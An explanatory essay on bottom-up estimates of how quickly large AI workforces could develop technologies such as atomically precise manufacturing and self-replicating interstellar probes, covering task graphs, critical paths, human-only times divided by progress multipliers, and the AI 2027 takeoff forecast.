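# How AI Labour Could Shorten the Time Needed to Develop a Technology: Bottom-Up Estimation Models

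## What a bottom-up estimate is and the quantities it uses

A bottom-up estimate of development time is a calculation of how long a particular technology would take to develop if AI systems did much or all of the work. The person making it names the technology, states assumptions about the AI systems' abilities, number and speed and the machines they can operate, and then works through the tasks needed to get from present knowledge to a working device. The result is a length of time, such as eight months or fifteen years, that holds only under the stated assumptions. Very few people have published such an estimate.

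The method began as a response to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Cotra argues that a vast population of superhuman AIs would invent things far faster than people could, including their own more powerful successors. A year or two into that process she expects "truly sci-fi technologies", and her examples are spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light and molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build objects molecule by molecule. JS Denain and Anson Ho quote her near the start of Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the essay in which they proposed bottom-up estimates as a line of research. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The essay gives its two authors' views, not necessarily the organisation's.)

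Cotra's forecast combines a claim about how good the AIs become with a claim about how hard the technology is. The first is that once AI systems do all of AI research, they improve quickly until human experts are far behind. Denain and Ho find this quite plausible, partly because of their own empirical work. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, disagrees. He calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself.

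Even if Naam is wrong and the AIs do become that good, a year or two may not be enough to develop a near-light-speed spacecraft, because the time needed also depends on how hard the spacecraft is to develop. As Denain and Ho put it, a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, so the same workforce would need more time for it. They complain that forecasters have thought hard about the workforce but have hardly considered how much work each technology requires.

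In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the spread of capable AI within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, and she calls the matter an open research problem. Her reasons are that this industry is lightly regulated, keen on new tools and already automating its own work, so they don't apply to a spacecraft that no industry yet makes.

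A simpler version of the forecast doesn't examine what the technology requires. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that another 500 years of progress would surely give humanity molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating probes, so superhuman AI with a hundredfold speed-up could develop them in about five years (500 divided by 100). The 500 years is a generous guess at how long people would need. The hundredfold speed-up is applied to all of science and engineering, as if experiments and construction sped up as much as thinking.

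### The procedure Denain and Ho proposed

The procedure in Epoch AI's essay has three steps. The first is to choose a technology and define it concretely. The essay's example is a self-replicating interstellar probe, a machine that can land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local materials, and launch those copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. The wording of the definition affects how much work the project includes. If it left out "from local materials", for example, the probe could carry ready-made parts for its copies, and the project would not include any mining or refining.

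The estimate then needs assumptions about AI, which can be brief. One might assume that each AI worker (one running copy of an AI system, doing work that a person would otherwise do) can replace any remote worker and runs on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The number of available chips then gives the number of workers. Alternatively, one can directly specify the number of workers, their speed and their actuators. An actuator is anything through which an AI acts on the physical world, such as a robot, a laboratory instrument or a person following its instructions.

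People belong in that definition because they may be the most capable actuators available for some time. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss a workforce in which an AI tells people with cameras and earpieces exactly what to do. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. An analyst who allows only robots could therefore get a much later date than one who also allows people, even if both assume the same AI.

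The last step is to estimate how long AI workers of this kind would need to get the technology working, or what resources they would use along the way. Denain and Ho want analysts to repeat the estimate under different assumptions. For example, an analyst could estimate how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with a large number of AIs that match human ability and work at human speed, then repeat the estimate for AIs that work a hundred times faster.

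Denain and Ho avoid having to model minds much smarter than any person's, which may be impossible, by modelling weaker ones. They consider a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If an analyst can show that these AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs could do it too, and nobody needs to know how. If the expert-level AIs would probably fail, smarter ones might still succeed. But the analyst could then point to the experiment or machine that the expert-level AIs could not get past, and people who disagree about superintelligence could argue about whether more intelligence would help at that point.

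The closest existing practice is exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics whether and how people could build something that they cannot build yet. One of its successes was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 argument that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. Denain and Ho describe their proposal as exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI added. They could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, which examines how quickly a solar power system built by abundant robot labour could double in size. Even this is not an exact match, because it assumes decades of engineering advances, whereas a bottom-up estimate of development time would have to work out how long those advances take.

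### Why a growth model does not give the answer

Economists have a well-developed top-down method for studying how AI might affect the world. Their growth models describe the whole economy with a few totals, such as labour, capital and output, and show how these change together. Epoch AI also built a growth model, *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model.

GATE has three parts. In the first, investment in chips, data centres and research produces "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In the second, the amount of effective compute determines what fraction of the economy's labour tasks AI can perform and how much AI labour is available for each. The third, macroeconomic part combines that labour with human workers and capital to produce output, some of which goes back into AI. Users can change assumptions, such as how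 easily AI labour substitutes for human labour, and see how output, consumption, investment and automation develop over time.

None of these quantities is a technology. GATE also leaves out all productivity growth unrelated to AI development, and its paper states that the model therefore cannot capture how research outside AI affects productivity. Bottom-up estimates are about that research, such as work on nanotechnology, spacecraft or vaccines. Leaving it out is a reasonable simplification for studying growth, but it makes GATE unsuitable for bottom-up estimates.

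A more detailed growth model would still rely on GDP, which adds up the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. GDP can rise because an economy makes far more of what it already knows how to make, so growing ten times faster doesn't necessarily mean fitting a century of progress into a decade. A technology in development contributes little to GDP beyond its research spending, so a hundredfold rise in GDP is compatible with molecular nanotechnology arriving early, late or never. Denain and Ho ask whether, after such a rise, people would have spread to the stars or learned to upload their brains, which can't be determined from GDP. They also cite the possibility that real GDP growth would fall during full automation, even while growth was explosive in every intuitive sense.

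Comparisons with biology don't help estimate how long it would take to invent something that multiplies quickly, either. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply very fast, but this is weak evidence about how fast AI-run industry could multiply.

### Total work, calendar time, and more or faster workers

An estimate for a single technology uses a few quantities from ordinary project planning, which we can illustrate with invented figures for building a house. Four builders lay the foundation in two weeks, then wait four weeks for the concrete to harden. They build the walls in six weeks, the roof in four and the interior in eight. Meanwhile, a joiner in a workshop spends three weeks making the kitchen. The house is ready after 24 weeks. The four builders worked for 20 of those, which makes 80 weeks of labour, and the joiner's three bring the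 total to 83, or about 1.6 years of one person's work.

If the crew doubles to eight and every job splits evenly, the 20 weeks of building shrink to ten and the house is ready after 14 weeks. In practice, building takes longer than ten weeks because eight people get in each other's way and only one electrician can work at the fuse box at a time.

If the crew stays at four but each person works twice as fast, the house is again ready after 14 weeks. This time the work doesn't have to be divided among more people, because the one electrician at the fuse box is also twice as fast. Similarly, faster AI workers shorten any task that consists of someone working, while additional AI workers help only where several can work at once.

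Neither makes the concrete harden faster. Builders working a hundred times as fast would finish their 20 weeks of work in a single working day, but would still wait four weeks for the foundation to harden. The house would take 4.2 weeks, a little under six times faster than before. A second joiner would save no time in any of these cases, because no other task depended on the kitchen being finished.

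| Term | Meaning | In the house example |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Time as it passes in the world, from the start of a project to its end | 24 weeks with the ordinary crew |
| Human-only time | The calendar time a project would take if people did it without the AI in question | Also 24 weeks |
| Person-year | The work one person does in a year | The house takes about 1.6 of them |
| Speed factor | How many times faster than a person one AI worker completes a given task | 100, if AI workers replace the builders in the fastest crew |
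| Progress multiplier | How many times faster the whole project advances with AI than without it | A little under 6 for that crew |
| Task graph | A list of a project's tasks showing which must end before others can start | Foundation, hardening, walls, roof and interior in sequence, with the kitchen alongside |
| Critical path | The longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, which sets the shortest possible project time | The 24 weeks from foundation to interior |
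| Bottleneck | A task or input that holds back the whole project however fast the rest becomes | The hardening concrete |

A speed factor equals the progress multiplier only if everything on the critical path speeds up by the same amount, but the two are easy to confuse.

### When the clock starts and stops

A bottom-up estimate covers the time from the day the assumed AI exists to the day the technology works. It doesn't include the time until such AI exists or the time needed to mass-produce the technology, though people often confuse the three when they argue about AI and technology.

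Forecasters disagree widely about when such AI will exist. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, puts the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can manage in real work are much shorter than implied by the benchmark trends behind many early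 dates.

People who disagree about when the AI will exist could accept the same bottom-up estimate. If it gives three years of development once the AI exists, someone who expects the AI in 2027 would expect the technology in 2030, and someone who expects the AI in 2040 would expect the technology in 2043.

Mass production follows development and can take longer. Lee gives the example of Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that worked well when he saw it six years earlier but still isn't everywhere. For humanoid robots, he expects 10 to 20 years between a prototype that can do what a person does and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable machines. Cotra and Lee disagree about much of this, but Cotra's illustration of steady growth, with output doubling every year, gives a similar figure. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, the total passes 100 million in the fourteenth year and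 a billion in the seventeenth. Output could double much faster once AI runs the factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* projects that the amount of physical labour will eventually double in days or weeks, though it also projects that this industrial growth will begin after the rapid improvement of AI and proceed more slowly.

The boundary between development and production is not always clear. If developing a technology requires a million robots, the time needed to make them counts as development time. An estimate therefore has to specify whether development ends with one working device or a useful number of them. Cotra's phrase about AIs developing near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two could mean either.

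The estimator first defines the technology and the route to it, and estimates how long humans alone would take to develop it. The next step is to specify the AI workers and identify which tasks cannot be divided among extra workers and which cannot be sped up. The estimator combines all this into a calendar time, then changes the assumptions to see which of them affect the result (a sensitivity analysis), and tests the method on an existing technology, using only what people knew before it was developed (a hindcast).

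## Defining the technology and the route to it

### Writing an endpoint that people can check

The endpoint of an estimate describes what must exist for the technology to count as developed. It should be specific enough that two people who examine the same machine would agree on whether it qualifies. The description should therefore state what the device does, how well it does it and how many must exist, and whether development ends with a proof of principle (the central step has worked at least once), a prototype (a complete device works) or mass production.

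People define atomically precise manufacturing (APM), for example, in very different ways. Roughly, the term means building objects by mechanically guiding molecules into chosen positions, so that nearly every atom ends up where the designer wants it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) uses it for any assembly of materials with atomic precision. That includes DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold into designed shapes) and circuits patterned atom by atom on silicon. Both already exist, so under this definition the development time is zero.

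The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that set out in the early 2000s to build a molecular factory, describes a far more ambitious machine, perhaps small enough to sit on a desk, that would turn simple hydrocarbons such as propane into large products at "extremely low cost". Nobody has built one. The description gives no price or speed, so people could disagree about whether a given machine qualified.

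Ben Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, separates three versions:

- Core APM is any system of atomically precise machinery that assembles small molecules into useful products. Ribosomes, which join amino acids into proteins inside cells, already do this.
- Complex APM adds very stiff machinery that works in a vacuum, performs many operations per second and feeds larger and larger assembly systems.
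- Consequential APM must also make a wide range of complex, high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, and each kilogram of machinery must produce a kilogram of product within three days.

The estimate changes by decades depending on which achievement counts as developing the technology. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports placing pairs of carbon atoms on a silicon surface, so a project that only needed a proof of principle would be finished. Snodin's median date for technology about as capable as consequential atomically precise manufacturing is 2110, assuming it is feasible, and he calls that number "very made up".

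Going from a prototype to mass production might add very little time in this case. If a consequential APM system could make its own machinery, its mass could double every three days. Given enough raw material and power, one gram would grow to a tonne in twenty doublings, or two months.

Counting an interstellar probe as developed only once it has copied itself in another star system, rather than at launch, adds a wait that no workforce can shorten. Even at half the speed of light, the probe would take more than eight years to reach the nearest star, and its signal would take another four to come back.

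A checkable endpoint for a nanofactory might be a one-kilogram machine that makes a kilogram of diamond-like parts from propane every three days for less than $1,000, and does so for a month while outside inspectors watch.

### Exploratory engineering, with a probe as the example

The estimator then uses exploratory engineering to find a route from present technology to the endpoint. The estimator checks that known physics permits the device and finds a design that would work, then lists the tools and materials for that design, the tools for making those tools, and so on back to things that people can already make. The estimator marks each step "known" if people already do it at roughly the required performance, "plausible" if a design obeys known physics but nobody has built it, and "unknown" if nobody can yet say what would work.

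Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) did much of this for self-replicating probes in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to know how surprising it is that we see no aliens, so they asked whether a civilisation like ours could send probes to every galaxy within reach.

They made two assumptions. The first is that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, which implies that self-replicating machines are possible (because acorns exist) and so is AI (because brains exist). The second is that people can automate any task they can perform, which implies that mines and factories could run and expand by themselves.

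They calculated most of the rest. Their starting point was the replicator, the part that lands and copies itself. They set its mass at 30 grams by comparison with seeds, and used a detailed 1980 design weighing 500 tonnes as an upper limit. The replicator has to slow down when it arrives, so they worked out how much rocket it must carry, which depends on this equation:

m₀/m₁ = exp( artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c) )

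Here m₀ is the probe's mass before braking, m₁ is the mass that lands, v is the cruising speed, u is the rocket's exhaust speed and c is the speed of light. For a nuclear fission rocket, they put u at about 4% of c. Stopping from 50% of c then takes about a million kilograms of probe for every kilogram that lands, so a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of about 31 tonnes, which they rounded up to 35. Stopping from 80% of c would take about a trillion kilograms for every kilogram that lands.

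About 116 million galaxies are within reach at half the speed of light, and Armstrong and Sandberg would send two probes to each in case one hits dust. A launcher powered by the sun's whole output could send them all in half an hour. The six hours in the title of their paper, "Eternity in Six Hours", are for faster, fusion-powered probes. A swarm of mirrors around the sun would capture its output, and the material for them would come from taking Mercury apart. Mining starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The mined material becomes new solar collectors about five years later, and their power speeds up the mining. Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

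Most of this follows from the number of probes. Launching a single 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light would take roughly a year and a half of the world's current energy use, which is a lot but would not require dismantling a planet.

The table marks the main steps of the route. The marks are a rough judgement and other people might choose differently.

| Step | How Armstrong and Sandberg treated it | Mark |
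|---|---|---|
| Turn sunlight into power with mirrors and heat engines | Calculated the area and mass of the mirrors | Known |
| Launch the probe with electromagnetic coils | Assumed an efficiency of 50%, based on published designs | Plausible |
| Brake with a fission rocket | Calculated its mass, assuming 90% of the theoretical efficiency | Plausible |
| Mine Mercury without people | Assumed full automation, then calculated the mining time | Plausible |
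| Survive collisions with dust | Calculated the losses from an estimated dust density | Unknown for long flights inside our galaxy |
| Copy a 30-gram machine from asteroid rock | Assumed it, because living things copy themselves | Unknown |

None of Armstrong and Sandberg's figures is a development time. The 31 years begin when automated mining equipment is already working on Mercury. They expect self-replicators and AI to be available "over the next few millennia", and write that estimating when anyone could build such machines is much harder than showing that physics allows them. Their conclusion that the project could start within decades, which Epoch AI's essay repeats, depends on assuming technologies that would take nearly all of the development work. A device that physics allows could need ten years of work or a thousand, so physical possibility is not evidence of speed, though people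 often treat it that way, as here.

Someone estimating development time would also study different steps from someone asking whether the project is possible. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg ranked further analyses by priority, giving three stars to learning how much large dust there is in space and only one to better designs for self-replicating installations. This order makes sense for judging feasibility, because dust could prevent the project. For estimating development time it should probably be reversed, since inventing a factory that copies itself from raw rock is likely to take much longer than surveying dust.

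The probe may also depend on APM because of dust. Sandberg estimates that an unshielded probe could travel about a thousand parsecs (some 3,000 light-years) in our galaxy, and less in its dustier parts. That is enough to reach nearby stars, but a probe that crosses the galaxy in one flight needs a shield. He thinks people could make one if they could build atomically precise structures, so an estimate for that probe would have to include the time needed to develop APM.

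### Turning the route into a task graph

To turn a route into a task graph, the estimator defines a checkable result for each step and lists the other results that the step depends on. The estimator then gives each task a range of durations, and adds a probability of failure for any task that nobody knows how to do.

The Nanofactory Collaboration had a four-stage plan. Its members would first demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, which means forming chemical bonds by pressing reactive molecules together at chosen points. They would then assemble complex structures under programmed control, run many assembly tools in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory that could copy itself. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), a computational physicist's history of the project, reports that the members expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories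 by 2030.

The plan had not allowed for a problem in its first stage. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who led the only experimental team, told titotal that diamond was extremely hard to image. After ten months his team had only a few blurry pictures, and it switched to silicon. Without clear images, nobody could tell whether an atom had gone where it should, so the collaboration's years of calculations about the best tool for diamond had no practical use.

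This is a step that someone must first discover how to do, but the plan allows no time for that discovery. A more detailed graph makes such steps easier to notice.

| Task | What it needs first | Mark in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design a molecular tool and simulate its reaction | Nothing | Known, with limited accuracy |
| Make the tool | A design | Known for some tools |
| Prepare a clean surface and image its atoms | Nothing | Known for silicon, very hard for diamond |
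| Place one group of atoms and check the result | The tool and the imaged surface | Known for carbon on silicon |
| Build a complex structure by programmed steps | Reliable placement | Plausible |
| Run many tools in parallel | Programmed assembly | Plausible |
| Build a factory that copies itself | Parallel assembly, plus supplies of energy and raw material | Unknown |

The estimator can't know when a discovery will come, but can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. For imaging diamond, one might assume a 30% chance of success within a year, a 40% chance of success after one to five years, and a 30% chance that it never works well enough.

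Experimenters also rarely get a tool right the first time, so they go through rounds of designing it, testing it and finding out what went wrong. A task graph has no loops, so the estimator has to guess how many rounds the team will need and multiply that number by the time each round takes.

### Several routes to the same endpoint

Moriarty's switch to silicon is an example of trying another route when the first one fails. APM has at least two main routes. On the "hard path", people use the very fine tip of a scanning probe microscope to sense and position single atoms. On the "soft path", they use designed proteins to build simple molecular machines, then use those machines to build stiffer ones.

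If separate teams try the hard and soft paths at the same time, the technology is finished when the first team succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that the hard path has a 50% chance of working and would take four years, while the soft path has an 80% chance and would take ten. If the two chances are independent, there is a 50% chance of finishing in four years, a 40% chance of finishing in ten and a 10% chance that neither path works. If only the soft path works, a single team that first spent four years finding out that the hard path fails would finish in 14 years instead of ten.

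A large AI workforce could pursue many routes at once if it had enough laboratories. If ten independent routes each have a 20% chance of working within five years, the chance that at least one works is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But routes are often not independent. If all ten require tools to work side by side without sticking together, and nobody can achieve that, all ten fail. The estimator should therefore put a shared task into the graph once, instead of giving each route a separate chance of completing it.

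Every uncertain step in a route has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Snodin gives a 16% chance that transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives by 2040. He multiplies this by a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible and a 40% chance that the AI leads to it by 2040, which gives about 3%. A bottom-up estimate assumes that the AI exists, so it would leave out the 16% and multiply only the other two numbers, which gives 20%. When the chance of success is below 50%, there is no median date, so the estimator should report the chance of success by various dates instead.

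The definition of the endpoint determines which routes count. Snodin puts the chance that consequential atomically precise manufacturing is feasible at 5–25%, and the chance for any nanoscale technology with similar manufacturing abilities at 20–70%. In the comments under titotal's post, Kokotajlo guesses that there is about a 50% chance of some extremely powerful nanofactory, but only about 5% that it will consist of diamond-like material. An estimator interested in what a nanofactory could do should leave the material out of the definition.

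### The dispute over atomically precise manufacturing

The idea of APM comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed in 1981 that people could reach it by designing proteins. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that the difficulty of protein design blocked this route for 40 years, and that AI has now removed the obstacle. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was part of that change. Drexler accepts that a long series of developments remains, including several more generations of materials and devices. But he expects design to be the bottleneck again, so he thinks the speed of progress will depend on AI.

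titotal doubts that better design would help so much. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for most systems of interest, so chemists use approximations, and good simulations can still take weeks on a supercomputer. One simulation of a tool for placing two carbon atoms on diamond failed in four out of five runs. The collaboration's researchers later ran a more advanced simulation, in which a tool of the same type worked every time. titotal finds the later result hard to believe, but only an experiment could show who is right.

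Drexler and titotal are partly talking about different tasks. Drexler writes that existing software can easily model the machinery. That claim is most convincing for stiff moving parts, which push against each other without forming or breaking chemical bonds. titotal's objection is about modelling the chemical reactions, where a small error in the calculated energy can change which bond is predicted to break.

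Blue and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa ran into this problem. Their method came from *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025). A tool molecule carrying two carbon atoms stands on one surface, and the experimenters lower a silicon chip until the carbon bonds to it. When they pull the chip away, the carbon can stay on the chip, or the tool can keep the carbon and tear out a silicon atom. The calculated strengths of the two bonds holding the carbon, 5.184 and 5.213 electronvolts, were too close for the researchers to predict the result from them. The carbon stayed on the chip in 107 of 197 attempts.

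The same experiments also support Drexler. The team wanted a tool that would only remove silicon, and calculated that replacing one germanium atom in the molecule with carbon would give a stronger bond. They made that change, shortened the molecule's legs, and the new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. Simulation was accurate enough to suggest a good design, though the team still had to make and test the molecule.

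This progress goes beyond what critics had seen in 2023, when Moriarty said that nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Kirby, 2026) also reports control over the position and bonding of carbon structures on silicon. But the longest sequence that Blue and colleagues describe removed only about ten atoms, and a nanofactory would need vastly more operations.

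It is also unclear whether AI could help with these reactions as much as it did with proteins. AlphaFold learned from a public collection of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. Nobody has a comparable collection for mechanosynthesis, so laboratories would probably have to produce much of the data first.

The disagreement matters most for the number of rounds of design and testing. Suppose developing a reliable tool takes 20 six-week rounds, each with one week of design and five in the laboratory, for a total of 120 weeks. If AI makes design instantaneous but the team still needs 20 rounds, the work takes 100 weeks. If AI also improves the simulations so much that five rounds are enough, it takes 25 weeks. Drexler's view is much closer to the 25-week case, and titotal's to the 100-week case.

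They could also be wrong about how long a round takes. In the exchange under titotal's post, Kokotajlo says that a million superintelligent AIs would produce insights easily, and that they would be limited by either experimental data or computing power. titotal expects experiments to be the bottleneck, because people in a laboratory work at human speed and an automated laboratory would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo thinks that AIs directing a cooperative country's workers could build one in a year or two. An estimator can add building the automated laboratory to the graph as a separate task, and see how much the final date changes when that task takes one year or five.

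## Estimating the time people would need and dividing it by a speed-up

The simplest way to get a calendar time is to estimate how long people would take without the AI, then divide by how much faster the whole project advances with it:

calendar time = human-only time ÷ progress multiplier

If people would need three years to finish a project and AI makes it advance five times as fast, the project takes about seven months. Eli Lifland gives this example in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview about the fullest published forecast that uses this method. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

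AI systems may improve while a project is running, so the speed-up can change. The estimator then multiplies the length of each period by the speed-up during it, which gives the time people would have needed to make the same progress, and adds up these times until they reach the total people would need for the project. Suppose people would need ten years, and AI makes progress 2 times faster in the first year, 5 times faster in the second and 10 times faster after that. The first two years would produce the progress people would make in seven, and the remaining three years' worth would take 0.3 years, so the project would take 2.3 years.

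| Period | Multiplier | Human-equivalent progress | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second year | 5 | 5 years | 7 years |
| Next 0.3 years | 10 | 3 years | 10 years |

The project takes 2.3 years. Dividing ten years by the average of the three multipliers would give about 1.8 years, which is too short because the project spends most of its time at the lower multipliers.

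The multiplier has to compare AI with people at the same stage of the project. Research often gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so a team whose AI makes it ten times faster than people would be today might still progress no faster than people did five years ago. Lifland told AXRP that in its original forecast of when AI would automate coding, his group wrongly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve at twice the old rate, with no allowance for the research getting harder. Dividing a human-only time by a multiplier avoids this mistake if the human-only time starts from the same stage and already allows for growing difficulty.

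### Three ways to get the human-only time

One way to estimate the time people would need is to write down how long each task in the task graph would take them, then add up the durations along the longest chain. These durations assume a particular team and budget, usually the same from start to finish. If the estimator pictured four chemists sharing one microscope, the total is the time that team would need. The total tends to be too short because it leaves out tasks nobody thought of, such as learning to image diamond, which was missing from the Nanofactory Collaboration's plan.

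Estimates based on past projects avoid that problem, because the projects' durations include whatever went wrong. But those durations also reflect any growth in staff and funding and any improvement in tools along the way. The estimator also has to decide which projects are similar enough, and for a self-replicating probe there may be none. Denain and Rivière (2026) combine this approach with the first one in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, using comparable industries, factory construction times and the supply of components to estimate how quickly companies could make more robots.

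The growth of the team can matter as much as the AI. Ten people would need ten years for a project that takes 100 person-years. If the team doubled every year and the work divided perfectly, they would do 10, 20 and 40 person-years of work in the first three years and finish about four and a half months into the fourth. An estimator who took that 3.4-year duration from the historical record would be wrong to apply it to a fixed team of ten.

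For steps with no precedent, the estimator can only ask experts. If asked "how long would this take?", an expert will probably imagine the real world, in which funding grows and colleagues use AI. The estimator therefore has to ask about a world without the AI and specify whether staff and budgets grow in it. Even careful forecasters find this difficult. Lifland thinks the biggest weakness of his own forecast is that it's hard to know how to ask how many years humans would need without AI.

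The human-only time can assume either a fixed team or a growing one, as long as the speed-up multiplier assumes the same. If the human-only time assumes a fixed team but the multiplier compares AI with a growing one, the larger team makes the multiplier too small and the estimated calendar time too long.

Double counting has the opposite effect. It happens when the estimate of human-only time already includes some help from AI. Suppose a project would take people ten years without AI, but researchers already use AI that makes them 1.5 times faster. Someone who extrapolates from their current pace will estimate 6.7 years. If a future AI makes people five times faster than they would be with no AI, the project would take 10 ÷ 5 = 2 years. Dividing 6.7 by 5 instead gives 1.3 years, which is too low because it counts the present speed-up twice.

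The AI Futures Project found a mistake of this kind in its code, which had treated the current pace of AI research as the pace people would manage alone. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), this assumption became less accurate as AI began to speed up the research, and it made the predicted dates too early.

In principle, one could correct for this by measuring how much AI already helps, but estimates vary widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, thinks AI currently makes coding at AI companies about twice as fast, and treats 1.04 times as a rough lower bound. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic staff gave an average estimate of four times. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and worked at METR when he recorded the interview, said METR could no longer really measure the effect because nobody wanted to give up their AI.

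### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used the division method in *Takeoff Forecast* to estimate how quickly AI might improve itself. They published the forecast with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people within a few years. The technology in their estimate is more capable AI, and they divided its development into three steps between four milestones.

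The first milestone is a superhuman coder, which they assumed would exist in March 2027. It does the coding in AI research as well as a company's best coder but 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 times as many of these AIs as it has human researchers. They also assumed that the company gets no more computing power for training, so all progress comes from better software.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) | Median date (80% interval) |
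|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of zero, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: as good as the best human at all of AI research, with the same speed and numbers | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: as far above the best researcher as two steps from the median researcher to the best | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
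| Artificial superintelligence: similarly far above the best professional at every cognitive task | 2,000 | Not applicable | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The medians for the three steps add up to 118 years of human research, which the AIs would do in 13 months.

During each step the multiplier rises from one milestone's value to the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolated exponentially, so that the multiplier grows by a constant percentage. If it does so for each year of human-equivalent progress, adding up the periods gives a simple formula:

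T = H × (1/M₁ − 1/M₂) ÷ ln(M₂/M₁)

Here T is the calendar time, H is the human-only time, and M₁ and M₂ are the multipliers at the start and end of the step. For the first step, H is four years and the multipliers are 5 and 25, so T is 0.4 years, the same as if the multiplier had been about 10 throughout. The simulation gave a median of 0.3 years for this step because it included the 15% chance that the step takes no time. For the other two steps, the formula gives the same medians as the simulation, 0.3 and 0.16 years.

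The last step is the hardest and would take people 95 years, five times as long as the step before. AI would still finish it in two months, less time than it would need for any other step. The forecast of a rapid takeoff depends on the multiplier growing faster than the difficulty. If the multiplier stayed at 25 after the second milestone, the remaining 114 human-only years would take about four and a half years instead of under six months.

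Other forecasters fix the calendar time and estimate how much progress would fit into it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives its results as the number of years of progress that AI would compress into a year or less. Such figures are hard to compare with Kokotajlo and Lifland's because they define a year of progress differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite Tom Davidson, who has modelled the same process, as giving a 50% chance that fully automated AI research would squeeze three years of normal progress into one. A normal year includes growth in computing power, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think accounts for about half of current progress. Three normal years are therefore worth at least six of their software-only years, which is still far less than 118.

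### Where the four years and the fivefold speed-up came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the four years by considering what a superhuman coder might lack. They give a 15% chance that it would already be a superhuman researcher, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. They give a 25% chance that it would need only training on research tasks and that this training would take no more computing power than before. In that case, human engineers might need two years to build and test the training environments (80% interval 1 to 4 years).

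They give a 30% chance that the training would need much more computing power. Since the company has no more chips, researchers would first have to make training more efficient, which might take about five years (2 to 15). In the remaining 30% of cases, researchers would have to solve a scientific problem, such as how AI can learn from much less data. They guess that this would also take about five years (2 to 15).

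Their evidence for the scientific case is that AI researchers have overcome many similar obstacles in the past decade. Their example is the progress from AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the best human Go players in 2016, to EfficientZero, a 2021 system that learns games from far less experience. But the number of AI researchers and their computing power grew enormously in that decade, whereas the human-only time assumes that both stay fixed. If they had stayed fixed, the same progress might have taken much longer.

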